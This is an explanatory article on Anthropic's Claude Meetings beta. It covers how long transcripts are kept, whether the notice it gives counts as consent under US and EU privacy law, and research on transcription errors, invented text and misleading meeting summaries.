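| Chats that a user deletes | They leave the chat history at once and Anthropic's storage within 30 days | Unclear |
| Chats flagged for breaking the usage policy | Anthropic keeps the content for up to 2 years and the safety scores for up to 7 | Unclear |
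| Feedback, such as a thumbs-down | Anthropic keeps the related data for 5 years | Unclear |

Anthropic's custom retention periods apply most clearly to documents and whiteboards, because Anthropic calls these artifacts and the periods cover artifacts. The period runs from the last time someone opened or edited the artifact. With a 30-day period, an event plan last opened on 1 March is due for deletion after 31 March. If a colleague opens it on 30 March, the 30 days start again, so a plan that people keep consulting could last for years.

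In ordinary chats, Anthropic generally deletes an artifact separately from the conversation that produced it. If meetings work the same way, a company that wants to remove all traces of a discussion would have to find and delete any documents Claude wrote from the transcript, such as an event plan, as well as the transcript itself. A custom retention period doesn't delete artifacts that someone has published with a public link.

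It's much less certain that a custom retention period deletes transcripts. Anthropic lists some products that these periods don't cover, including Claude Tag but not Claude Meetings. But it doesn't list meeting transcripts among the things they do cover either.

Claude Tag is another beta that stores transcripts of group conversations. Anthropic keeps those transcripts until someone takes a specific action to delete them, such as disconnecting the Slack workspace. Turning Claude Tag off deletes nothing, and a company's custom retention period applies to the artifacts Claude Tag publishes but not to its transcripts. Claude Meetings may work the same way, so its transcripts might remain after an owner's 30-day period ends or after the feature is turned off.

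Competitors' rules are easier for administrators to find. OpenAI applies a workspace's retention policy to record mode's transcripts and summaries. Google lets administrators set retention rules for Meet recordings and their associated logs, including transcripts and the notes its Gemini assistant takes. Meeting notes and copies of recordings must also follow the rules for Google Drive.

An owner who needs transcripts deleted by a certain date can check the retention period in Anthropic's help article, "Use Claude Meetings", and ask Anthropic to confirm it in writing. Team customers can't set a custom period because that option is available only on Enterprise plans.

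Shortening a retention period also carries a risk for Enterprise owners, because saving the change schedules anything older than the new limit for permanent deletion. An owner who cut the period from a year to 30 days to get rid of old transcripts might lose event plans that colleagues still needed, while the transcripts remained.

### Training on customers' meetings

Anthropic's retention rules also don't determine whether it may use meeting transcripts to train its models. Customers need to check their contract for this. The contract may also let Anthropic anonymize an organization's data for research or statistics, in which case Anthropic may keep the anonymized data longer.

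Anonymizing a meeting is difficult because removing the speakers' names from a discussion of an unreleased product doesn't hide which company is making it. A customer whose calls regularly cover such subjects should check the clause on anonymized data as well as any clause on training.

Otter, which also transcribes meetings, has been sued over claims that it trained its transcription tool on users' conversations, according to Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*. Those claims don't show that Anthropic does the same, but they are a good reason for customers to read the contract before adding Claude to sensitive calls.

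### Organizations that can't use the beta

Anthropic excludes organizations with any of three data arrangements, according to Digital Matters:

- **Zero data retention** means that Anthropic doesn't keep the customer's data after processing it. A meeting page that people can reopen a month later requires Anthropic to keep data.
- **A HIPAA-ready configuration** is a setup for organizations that handle patient information under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital's transcripts could contain patients' names and diagnoses, so Anthropic would need to protect them as health records.
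- **Customer-managed encryption keys** let the customer control the keys that unlock its stored data. Anthropic would have to make transcripts, summaries and screen descriptions work with those keys.

These explanations are inferences. Sugue reports the same exclusions but gives no reason from Anthropic. If the inferences are right, Anthropic could admit hospitals and customers who use their own encryption keys once it builds the necessary protections. Zero data retention is a harder problem, because storing the meeting is part of the product.

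One solution might be to store meeting pages on the customer's own systems. Anthropic already does something similar with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a service that detects misuse of its models. In Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026), the bank Wells Fargo says its logs stay in an environment it manages, under its own keys, while Anthropic runs the detection. Anthropic hasn't announced a version of Claude Meetings that does this.

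The exclusion may also affect companies that already let Anthropic store their conversations. In June, Anthropic said that an Enterprise customer could have zero data retention for Claude Code while ordinary Claude chats followed standard retention. A company might have chosen this to protect its source code but not mind Anthropic storing its meeting notes. If Anthropic excludes the whole organization, the company's sales team can't use Claude Meetings because of a setting chosen for its programmers.

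### Sending transcripts to other companies

Customers will soon be able to send Claude's transcripts to tools including Granola, Fireflies and Otter, as well as Gong and Attention, which analyze sales calls. Sugue also lists Plaud, which sells recording devices. Anthropic refers to "partners like" these, so it may add others.

The transfer would help a sales team that already keeps its client calls in Gong, because Claude's transcripts could go there too. But sending a transcript creates a second copy, and the other company's terms govern how long it keeps that copy, who can read it and whether it may train on it. Deleting the meeting page in Claude presumably wouldn't delete the copy in Gong.

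The second copy may also be visible to different people. A meeting page in Claude is initially shared with the people on the invitation, while a sales tool might show every call to the whole sales department. An organization should compare the access settings in both products before it turns on a transfer.

Anthropic is unlikely to take responsibility for what happens in the other tool. Anthropic's *Fireflies*, which covers a connector that brings transcripts into Claude, repeats the company's usual warning about outside developers' tools. The new transfers will send data out of Claude, so Anthropic will probably have even less control over it.

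Outside guests have the least say over where a transcript goes. A client might accept that Claude is transcribing a call and never learn that the company later sent the transcript to Otter. It isn't yet clear whether any member will be able to send a transcript or an owner will have to approve it first.

### Transcripts as evidence in a lawsuit

Some corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start, according to a New York Times report described in PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). A stored transcript can become evidence, which is one reason to be wary of notetakers.

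In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, which can include emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. This process is called discovery. Suppose someone planning the customer event jokes in a meeting that nobody follows the venue's safety rules anyway, and a visitor is later injured there. If the meeting has a transcript, the visitor's lawyer could ask for the exact words instead of having to learn about the joke from someone who remembered it.

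A transcript can also help the company, since it might show that the team took the rules seriously and agreed to hire extra safety staff. But the company can't produce only the helpful parts when the other side is entitled to the rest. Because Claude saves no audio, neither side could replay the joke to check whether the speaker sounded serious or whether Claude got the words right.

A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records, even if its normal policy is to delete them. Its lawyers issue a legal hold, and deleting a transcript after that can lead to penalties. Google's holds on Drive files also cover Meet recordings, transcripts and Gemini notes. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar hold in its instructions for custom retention periods, so an Enterprise customer with a 30-day retention period might have to lengthen it for everyone or save the relevant material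 elsewhere.

Attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, so the other side in a lawsuit can't demand them. A transcript of a meeting with a lawyer may still be privileged, but the company has to keep it confidential. If an employee sends it to an outside consultant, the other side can argue that the company gave up the protection.

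Claude Meetings makes that kind of mistake easier. Suppose a company lawyer joins the event call for ten minutes to explain who would be liable for an accident. The advice goes into the same transcript as the catering and the timeline, and the recap email links every invited colleague to that transcript. One of them might later send the whole transcript to a partner tool because they need the catering details. If a lawsuit follows, the company's lawyers would have to find the advice and argue that it is still privileged.

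The other side might also argue that letting an outside company's AI process the conversation made it less confidential. The company holding the meeting could reply that Anthropic is a service provider, much like its email host. That may well be a good answer, but a cautious lawyer would rather not depend on it. The simplest precaution is to remove Claude for the legal discussion.

Board meetings need similar care because a transcript preserves the doubts and half-formed ideas that directors raise, while minutes usually record only the decision and a brief reason. Digital Matters advises boards with a minutes policy to decide how AI notes fit into it before anyone adds Claude to a call. If a board approves two pages of minutes and leaves the full transcript on the meeting page, the other side in a lawsuit can ask for both.

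## Does a notice in the chat amount to consent?

Claude's name in the participant list and its notice in the chat show people that it is on the call, but neither is a request for consent. Anthropic leaves that request to its customers and tells them to make sure everyone on their calls is "OK with being transcribed".

A user who follows this instruction does more than give notice, since someone can read a notice and still object. But Anthropic doesn't explain how to get everyone's agreement or describe a button that people must click before Claude starts transcribing. Its announcement doesn't quote the notice, so it's unclear whether the notice mentions the transcript or tells people how to object.

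Google Meet has a stricter option. Google's *Require explicit consent for Take Notes with Gemini, recordings, and transcripts* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that makes people on supported devices actively agree before automatic notes, recording or transcription begins. Google describes it only for Meet's own features, so it may not cover Claude.

### People who miss the notice or can't act on it

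Someone who joins late may never see the notice, like the client who arrived half an hour into the event call. People who dial in by phone can't see the chat or the participant list, so unless a colleague mentions Claude aloud, they get no more warning than they would from software hidden on somebody's laptop.

With auto-join, people first learn about Claude after they have arrived for a meeting they need to attend, and perhaps nobody on the call has considered whether Claude should be there. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026) reports that Otter's notetaker joins even meetings that its user has declined. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude does the same.

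An employee may see the notice and still be unable to refuse. Suppose a manager adds Claude to a performance review. The employee can object directly to the manager, leave their own review or remove Claude from the meeting page, which the manager would notice. Most people would probably say nothing, and the manager could infer very little from their silence about whether they agreed.

People also forget about a notetaker once they have seen it. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes the case of Lindsay Waninger, a scientist who lost her job during a remote meeting in February 2025. The Fireflies notetaker kept running after she left the call, and her colleagues, whatever notice they had received at the start, evidently weren't thinking about it. The transcript it later sent her showed one of them hoping that her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man".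 Waninger sued for sex discrimination in August 2026.

### One party's consent or everyone's

In the United States, the answer depends partly on where the people on the call are. The federal Wiretap Act (18 U.S.C. 2511) generally prohibits intercepting a private conversation unless one party has consented beforehand. The colleague who added Claude is normally that party, so under federal law the others don't have to agree.

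The exception applies only if the person who consented is part of the conversation. If auto-join sent Claude to a call the user skipped, the user's consent might not count. The company would then have to argue that someone on the call consented, perhaps by seeing Claude and continuing to talk.

The exception also doesn't apply if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong that people can sue over). Plaintiffs in the notetaker cases rely on this, arguing that the companies' alleged violations of state privacy law cancel the user's consent. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains this argument in its account of the Granola suit.

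Lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg doubted that this would work. They wrote on 12 August 2026 that the federal appeals court for the western states requires a harmful purpose beyond the interception itself, while the Granola plaintiffs complain mainly about the recording. A day later, a judge in the same district let a federal wiretap claim against Otter go ahead. *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, by O'Connell, a consultant to wealth management firms, reports that the judge found the tortious-purpose theory plausible. The theory could still fail later, so the question remains open.

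Some states, including California, require everyone's consent. Two sections of California's Penal Code matter most here:

- **Section 631** prohibits secretly learning the contents of a communication while it is in transit, without the consent of all parties. It also covers anyone who helps or employs the eavesdropper, so a company that brings a notetaker into a call could be liable along with the vendor.
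- **Section 632** prohibits using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential conversation without the consent of all parties.

Under section 637.2, a person can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, and they don't need to have lost anything. If a court counted each call as one violation, a client could claim $20,000 from a company that unlawfully transcribed four calls with them.

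A company can't avoid these rules just by being based elsewhere. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the all-party rule to a brokerage whose Georgia office recorded calls with clients in California. A team in Texas that lets Claude transcribe a call with a client in California should therefore plan for California's rule.

*Kearney* also contains some of the best support for a notice. The court explained that a business doesn't break the rule if it adequately tells everyone at the start of a call that it intends to record, because anyone who objects can decline to continue. Similarly, under Washington State's statute, one party's announcement to all the others counts as their consent if it is reasonably effective, and any recording of the conversation has to include the announcement.

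Claude's notice fits these rules well when everyone is at a screen from the start, but it doesn't work well for the client who joins late or the person on the phone. Having a colleague tell everyone aloud would solve both problems, and the announcement should then appear in Claude's transcript.

Notice can help a company in California even if it doesn't amount to consent. A conversation isn't "confidential" under section 632 if the people in it could reasonably expect someone to record it, and a visible Claude makes that expectation more reasonable. Section 631, however, isn't limited to confidential conversations.

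The wording of the notice may matter too. Bleicher and Landis discuss *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, in which an AI voice agent answered a woman's call to a Chipotle restaurant. She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but argues that it didn't disclose that another company was receiving her words and using them for its own purposes. A guest who sees Claude's name in the participant list can at least guess which company's AI is on the call, but can't learn from the name what Anthropic may do with the transcript.

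### Does it help that Claude saves no audio?

Laws about recording may still apply to Claude Meetings even though it saves no audio, because intercepting a conversation and recording it are separate acts.

The Wiretap Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device. The definition doesn't require anyone to store the sound. Section 631 of the California code also covers reading or learning what a communication contains. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the interception is complete before Anthropic discards the sound.

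O'Connell takes this view and writes that "transcription is the interception." The Granola case may test it, since Granola also says it doesn't save audio, and the plaintiffs still sued it under both California sections. But Granola's users can capture a call without anyone else knowing, so a ruling against the company might not apply to a product that announces itself.

The lack of audio could help more under laws that apply only when a call is recorded. For example, section 632.7 of the California code prohibits recording certain calls on cellular and cordless phones without everyone's consent, so it could cover someone who dials in. A company using Claude could argue that a transcript isn't a recording of the call. The other side could reply that a transcript preserves the words, and that Claude must have held the sound at least briefly to produce it.

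### Is the vendor a third party to the call?

California's courts have long accepted that a party to a conversation can't eavesdrop on it. If a company uses a tool to listen to its own calls, the vendor can argue that the tool is just an extension of the company, like a tape recorder. Plaintiffs reply that a tape recorder's manufacturer doesn't receive the tapes. Much of the litigation over AI notetakers is about whether the vendor's comparison is right. None of the cases below involves Anthropic or Claude Meetings.

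The closest case is *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025 and now part of *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*, which combines four proposed class actions. Justin Brewer, who never had an Otter account, was on a call that another participant's Otter notetaker transcribed. ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege Otter joined calls automatically, took screenshots, made voiceprints to identify speakers and used the conversations to train its models, all without participants' consent.

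On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed. According to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026), these include claims under the federal Wiretap Act, California's privacy law and Illinois's biometric law. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

In the Otter case, the judge was deciding whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains. She found it plausible that Otter had used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing its models, and that this could make it an eavesdropper. Nobody has yet proved that Otter used conversations this way, so Clifford Chance overstates the ruling when it writes that the court held Otter to be a third-party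 eavesdropper.

Otter's notetaker and Claude both appear in the participant list, can join automatically, and capture some of what people show on screen. Otter also leaves it to users to get consent, telling them to "make sure you have the necessary permissions", and Anthropic's instruction is nearly the same. The Otter ruling therefore suggests that a visible bot and an instruction to users won't necessarily get a case dismissed early.

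ZwillGen's lawyers conclude from the complaint that a company whose product depends on other people's consent should either obtain that consent itself or build the product so that nobody can use it without getting consent first. Anthropic hasn't described doing either.

The main difference may be what the vendor does with the conversations. Anthropic's commercial terms have in the past barred it from training models on business customers' content. If a customer's current contract still does, Anthropic looks more like the tape recorder than Otter does in the plaintiffs' account. But a clause letting Anthropic anonymize meeting data for its own research would weaken that argument. The Granola plaintiffs also object to the use of anonymized data.

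Some judges consider what a vendor could do with call data, as well as what it actually does. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to several companies' customer service lines sued Google over its product that processed the calls. On 10 February 2025, a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that the court reasoned that a vendor counts as a third party if it has the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit. The court did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

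That August, another judge applied the same test to ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes orders for Domino's. The company's own website and privacy policy supported the claim that it used callers' data to improve its services, according to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025).

The capability test is harder on Anthropic than a test based on actual use. Anthropic stores the transcripts, so it could technically train on them even if it has promised not to. A court might decide that a binding promise removes the capability, or it might treat the promise as irrelevant until trial. A clear ban on training in the contract would give the customer a much better argument, but it wouldn't settle the question.

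Defendants sometimes win these cases. Holland & Knight (2026) found that early rulings on AI tools were mixed and had set no clear rules. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge granted summary judgment to the pizza chain Papa John's and Cognizant, its call-center provider, in a privacy case. California Courts' *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) notes that the decision could affect later suits under state wiretap laws.

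Anthropic might also argue that Claude is a party to the call, because it is on the participant list and people speak to it. This argument is strongest for speech addressed to Claude, such as "Claude, make a doc", and weaker when two colleagues spend the next twenty minutes arguing with each other about the venue. Bleicher and Landis doubt that a vendor's participation is necessarily the key question. They think an outside agent that captures a meeting in real time may need notice and consent anyway.

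### Voiceprints in Illinois

A voiceprint is a set of measurements that can identify a person by their voice. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to tell people in writing that it is collecting their voiceprints, why, and for how long. The company must also get a written release first, which can be electronic. People can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

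The plaintiff in *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in federal court in Illinois in December 2025, relies on this law. She alleges that Fireflies' speaker-recognition feature made voiceprints of people on calls who had never agreed to it. Barnes & Thornburg listed the case as pending in August 2026, with no ruling on the merits, along with a separate suit against Fireflies in California.

A chat notice would be a weak defense to a claim like this, because continuing to talk after seeing a message is not a written release. But the law applies to Claude Meetings only if it makes voiceprints, and Anthropic doesn't say it does. For now, Claude asks people who make certain spoken requests to confirm who they are, which suggests that it doesn't rely on their voices to identify them. It could label speakers in a transcript with the names Google Meet shows, without measuring anyone's voice.

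Processing speech doesn't necessarily involve making a voiceprint. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that, in a similar case against Meta, a judge let the claims continue because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained the plaintiff's recordings in a way that could identify her. If Anthropic later replaces the confirmation step with voice recognition, its customers in Illinois will need more than a notice.

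### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers meeting transcripts because they contain personal data. The company that decides to use Claude on its calls is normally the "controller", which carries most of the legal duties, and Anthropic would usually be a "processor" acting on the company's instructions.

Under the GDPR, a controller needs a lawful basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but the standard for consent is higher than in *Kearney*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains in its 2020 guidelines that people must give consent freely and through a clear action, so silence doesn't count. A person who sees Claude's notice and keeps talking may have consented under some US laws, but probably hasn't under the GDPR.

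Consent is even harder to rely on at work. The Board considers it unlikely that employees can refuse their employer without fearing some disadvantage, so their consent is usually invalid. It makes an exception when refusal has no adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew plans to film part of an office, and anyone who doesn't want to appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building. For Claude Meetings, the comparable alternative would be a call without Claude, or at least without a transcript, for anyone who asks. The option to leave the call wouldn't be enough in a meeting such as the employee's own performance review.

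Many companies will therefore turn to another lawful basis, legitimate interests. The company has to identify a real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that people's interests and rights don't outweigh it. A team could make a fair case for transcribing a planning call with many decisions to track. The case is weaker for a performance review, where a short written summary would do. People can object to the processing in either situation.

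Legitimate interests also aren't enough for certain sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or trade union membership. If a colleague says they will miss the customer event because of an operation, that reason goes into the transcript. The company would need an additional legal ground for keeping it, or would have to prevent Claude from capturing it.

Whichever lawful basis it chooses, the company has to inform people when it collects their data. Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to give details including who is responsible, the purpose and lawful basis, who receives the data, how long the company will keep it and what rights people have. Claude's notice is unlikely to contain all of this for each customer. Regulators accept a short message that leads to a fuller explanation, so the company could put a link to one in the calendar invitation. It would first have to ask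 Anthropic how long meeting transcripts are kept.

Some companies must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people and how to reduce them. Under the regulators' guidelines, a project with two of nine warning signs will usually need one. The signs include systematic monitoring, new technology and data about vulnerable people. The guidelines count employees as vulnerable because their employer has power over them. Turning on auto-join for staff could easily involve two of these signs, so a company would be wise to do the assessment first.

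National laws can add to these duties. In Germany, for example, employees' elected representatives, called works councils, have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. German criminal law also prohibits making an audio recording of someone's private speech without permission. A company could argue that Claude makes no such recording because it saves no audio, but the company should get legal advice before relying on that argument.

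Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has also required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious. An attendee named Claude and a notice in the chat probably meet this duty for people at a screen. Someone on the phone might need to be told aloud, if Claude interacts with them at all. Meeting this duty doesn't make the transcript lawful, because the company also needs a valid basis for keeping people's words.

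### Notice without a practical way to refuse

Claude's approach is easiest to defend when compared with hidden capture. People who can see Claude can ask what it saves, avoid a sensitive subject or leave, but they can't do any of this if a colleague is running software they don't know about. Barnes & Thornburg makes a related legal point about Granola, that a company can't argue people had a chance to object if they had no notice.

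There are also practical reasons to require only notice. People have long taken notes in meetings without asking everyone's permission, and if all forty people on a call had to agree, any one of them could stop the other thirty-nine from using Claude. When Claude is a visible participant, everyone at least knows it is there and can object openly.

But a transcript is much more complete than a colleague's notes, and the option to leave doesn't much help someone who needs to be there. A supplier hoping to keep a contract probably won't leave a call with its largest customer because of a notetaker. If the supplier stays, the customer may treat that as agreement, even though it shows only that the supplier cared more about keeping the contract than about avoiding the transcript.

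Outside guests have the fewest ways to refuse, because they have no setting to turn Claude off and depend on someone at the host company to remove it. Such a setting mattered in *Thele v. Google*, a case about Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet. Bleicher and Landis report that a judge found in July 2026 that the plaintiffs couldn't seek an injunction because they could turn the features off themselves.

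Some other notetakers give participants more control. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* notes that some let every participant pause or stop the transcription, while others allow only the host or subscriber to do so. According to Bridgewater State University's *Privacy Setting in AI Meeting Assistants Read.ai and Otter.ai*, typing "opt out" in the chat makes Read AI leave the meeting and delete everything it has collected. One person can therefore deprive the whole team of its notes, but nobody has to give a reason or ask for permission.

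A notice comes closest to consent when people can refuse with little consequence, as when a client learns about Claude before the call and knows the team will gladly take notes by hand. It is furthest from consent in a disciplinary meeting. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* recommends disclosing the notetaker and getting affirmative consent from everyone, which is more than Claude does by itself.

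For the customer event call, the organizer could mention Claude in the invitation and offer to leave it out. At the start, they could ask each person aloud, including anyone on the phone, whether they object, and add Claude only after everyone has agreed. Somebody would ask again when the client arrives halfway through. Auto-join makes this impossible because Claude may already be transcribing when the organizer asks, so a team that wants real consent should leave auto-join off for calls with guests and for sensitive meetings with staff.

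## What can go wrong when Claude mishears or is misled?

Even when everyone on a call agrees to be transcribed, the transcript may be wrong. Claude's notes, action items and documents all depend on what it heard people say, so one misheard word can end up in several of them.

Nobody seems to have published an accuracy or security test of Claude Meetings, or reported an incident in which it misquoted someone or leaked information. This isn't much reassurance, because the feature was less than a month old in early December 2026. Researchers have tested other systems, and their results show which mistakes are possible, but not how often Claude Meetings makes them.

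### Wrong words and invented ones

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate. They count the words the software got wrong, left out or added, and divide by the number of words people spoke.

*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) tested transcription products on recordings of 129 office meetings, about 13 hours in all. Products from ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI, Deepgram and OpenAI had word error rates between 30% and 39%. Adding background noise, such as chatter and typing, raised the rates to between 36% and 50%.

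Those rates are high for commercial products, but the test was hard. Each product received a single recording from one device in the room, and about 30% of the speech overlapped with someone else's. On most video calls each person has their own microphone, so Claude may well do better. It could have the same trouble when several people in a conference room share one microphone.

Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), who work on Cisco's video-call product Webex, report transcript quality in everyday use in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*. In a 30-day sample of 2,178 meetings, three-quarters of the transcripts scored at least 4 for overall quality, but 254 transcripts, or about 12%, had a lot of noise and scored 2 or less. A team could therefore get good notes for weeks and then a bad transcript of an important call.

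Invented text is harder to spot than a garbled word because it usually reads well, while a garbled word often makes the sentence look odd. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's Whisper software had invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people listen to 3,611 short clips of company earnings calls and mark any transcribed text with no basis in the audio. Seven speech recognition models, including four versions of Whisper, each invented text in between 21% and 44% of the clips. The researchers picked clips on which the models disagreed, so an ordinary call would have far less invented text. Even the person who settled disagreements couldn't clearly make out the words in 14% of the clips.

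On average, a speech model's ten most common inventions made up 55% of everything it invented, and typical ones were "thank you", "okay" and "yes". Most of the time these do no harm, but an invented "okay" just after someone proposes a price could look like agreement. The researchers also had an AI model rate how serious the inventions were. Even for the three speech models that mostly added harmless filler, it rated more than a quarter of the inventions as badly distorting the meaning.

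Software can't yet catch these errors reliably. The detector with the best overall score in the study found about 59% of the clips with invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

*Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports invented text in at most 0.014% of English samples from standard benchmarks, or about one in 7,000, for every model it compares. On speech that switches between languages, one model's rate reached 1.8%. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found low rates for two models on recordings from the European Parliament, but up to 20% on a noisier set of telephone conversations. A team that speaks one language into good headsets is probably much safer than one that mixes French and English over a poor connection.

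Accuracy also depends on who is speaking. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites an earlier study in which five leading systems made more errors with speakers of African American English than with white American speakers. One common cause is that a speaker may drop a word's last consonant, so "cold" sounds like "coal". The study is several years old, and current systems may have narrowed the gap, but *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* was still examining the problem in late 2025.

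If Claude has a similar weakness, the colleagues it mishears most will have to spend the most time correcting the notes. If they don't have the time, their suggestions may be left out of the plan.

### The right words under the wrong name

A transcript also has to show who said what. Vispute and colleagues used a stricter measure that counts a correctly recognized word as an error if it appears under the wrong speaker. By this measure, the five commercial services they tested had error rates between 34% and 55% on the original recordings. ElevenLabs's error rate rose only from 30% to 34%, while Deepgram's rose from 32% to 55%, so two services can recognize words about equally well but differ greatly in how well they identify speakers.

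The researchers work at Foyer, whose product ThyVoice was part of the comparison. ThyVoice did slightly worse than ElevenLabs on this measure, but it beat all five services on another test, in which a speaker had to keep the same identity from one meeting to the next.

Only twelve people took part in the 129 meetings in that other test, but the five services, which all relied on the same voice-matching tool, recorded between 14 and 75 different speakers. If someone asks what a colleague has promised over the past month, an answer based on a record that splits the colleague into six people could leave out most of the promises.

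Claude may avoid much of this by taking names from Google Meet, since each person on a call normally has their own account. That wouldn't help in the conference room, where everybody shares one account.

Assigning a task to the wrong person in the notes can do more damage than leaving it out. The person who offered to do an omitted task may still remember it. But if the notes name somebody else, that person may never read them, and the one who offered has less reason to remember the task. Vispute and colleagues mention this risk but haven't measured how often it causes trouble.

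### Summaries that leave things out or overstate them

A summary can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) write in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* that AI meeting summaries often contain invented or irrelevant material, or leave things out. When they had a model pick out the important facts and arrange them by theme before writing the summary, invention and omission each fell by 2 points on a 5-point scale. Anthropic hasn't described how Claude writes its notes, so it's unclear whether Claude does something similar.

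Zhong and colleagues had three OpenAI models summarize 114 meetings: 34 city council meetings, 22 internal company meetings and 58 White House press briefings. Two AI judges compared each claim in a summary with reference notes and checked how many of the points in those notes the summary covered.

The company meetings are the closest match to the calls Claude would join. There, the judges accepted 70% to 72% of the claims, and the summaries covered 84% to 96% of the points. GPT-5.4, a newer model tested later, was slightly more accurate, at just under 75%, and covered 92% of the points.

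The judges could reject a correct claim simply because the reference notes left it out, so the scores don't mean that more than a quarter of each summary was false. AI models had drafted those notes, and people had reviewed only the ones for the company meetings.

The researchers also had a single AI judge rate each summary as a whole, and it scored the same company summaries between 92% and 98% for accuracy. The actual share of false claims probably lies between the two results, and the study can't narrow it down much further.

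It does show that detailed notes leave out less than short ones but give people more to check. Across all the meetings, GPT-5.1 made about 40 claims per summary and missed about one reference point, while GPT-4.1 mini made 28 claims and missed five. But the judges rejected 18 of GPT-5.1's claims and 12 of GPT-4.1 mini's.

Most of the rejected claims were additions. The judges labeled 5,619 as unsupported and 3,224 as fabricated. Only 131 misstated how certain the speaker was. That error is easy to miss because every name and number in the sentence may be correct. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which looks at errors in summaries of financial texts, calls it an omission of qualifiers, where the summary drops the hedging and presents a tentative claim as definite.

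Asking another AI model to check the notes would catch some of these errors. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), GPT-5 was good at spotting summaries that distorted a speaker's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weaker at that but good at spotting words attributed to the wrong speaker. Both models are old, so current ones may do better.

### How a guess becomes a budget

Suppose the team planning the customer event meets in a conference room, with a few colleagues joining from home. A designer says, "We could maybe do it for forty thousand, if the venue gives us a discount." Nobody replies, and the conversation moves on to catering. The finance director shares the designer's microphone.

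| Record | What it says | What went wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "We could do it for forty thousand, if the venue gives us a discount," under the finance director's name | "Maybe" is missing, and so is the designer | The designer or the director, if they read it soon |
| Notes | The finance director approved $40,000 for the event | A suggestion has become a decision, and the discount has disappeared | Anyone who was listening at the time |
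| Action item | Book the venue within the $40,000 budget | A colleague now has a task that rests on the error | That colleague, if they ask who set the budget |
| Plan | Total budget: $40,000 | The figure no longer has a speaker or a condition | Only someone who traces it back |

The best time to catch this is before the call ends, while everyone who heard the designer is still there to object. Someone can take a minute to ask Claude for a list of the decisions so far, read it aloud and ask whether the team made each one.

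Mistakes are harder to catch after the call. A colleague who missed it can't tell a decision from a guess, and Claude saves no audio to check. Comparing the plan with the notes doesn't help, because they agree. The transcript helps only partly, because it shows that the figure depended on a discount but also seems to confirm that the finance director suggested it.

Claude may also use the wrong number in later calculations. If last year's event cost $55,000 and someone asks for a comparison, Claude can subtract correctly and report that the team is saving $15,000. The correct arithmetic makes the budget look as if somebody has checked it.

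These are all ordinary errors. The transcript loses one word and a name, and the summary tidies up a vague sentence. A team could reduce the risk just by having people say clearly when they have decided something ("so we're agreed on forty thousand") and when they haven't.

### Answers that everyone can read

Anthropic warns that everyone on the call can see what Claude posts in the chat, so even an accurate answer can cause trouble. Claude's permission rule keeps a designer out of the finance director's files, but it does less to stop the director from accidentally revealing something.

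The first time the director asks a question that needs a file, the permission request at least gives the director a moment to think about who else is on the call. But the director has to approve the search before knowing what Claude will find. A question about last year's catering might bring up both the total and a discount the caterer wanted kept confidential.

Later typed questions may go through without an identity check. When a question is spoken, the director can use the check to reconsider, but it only establishes who is speaking, not whether everyone else should see the answer.

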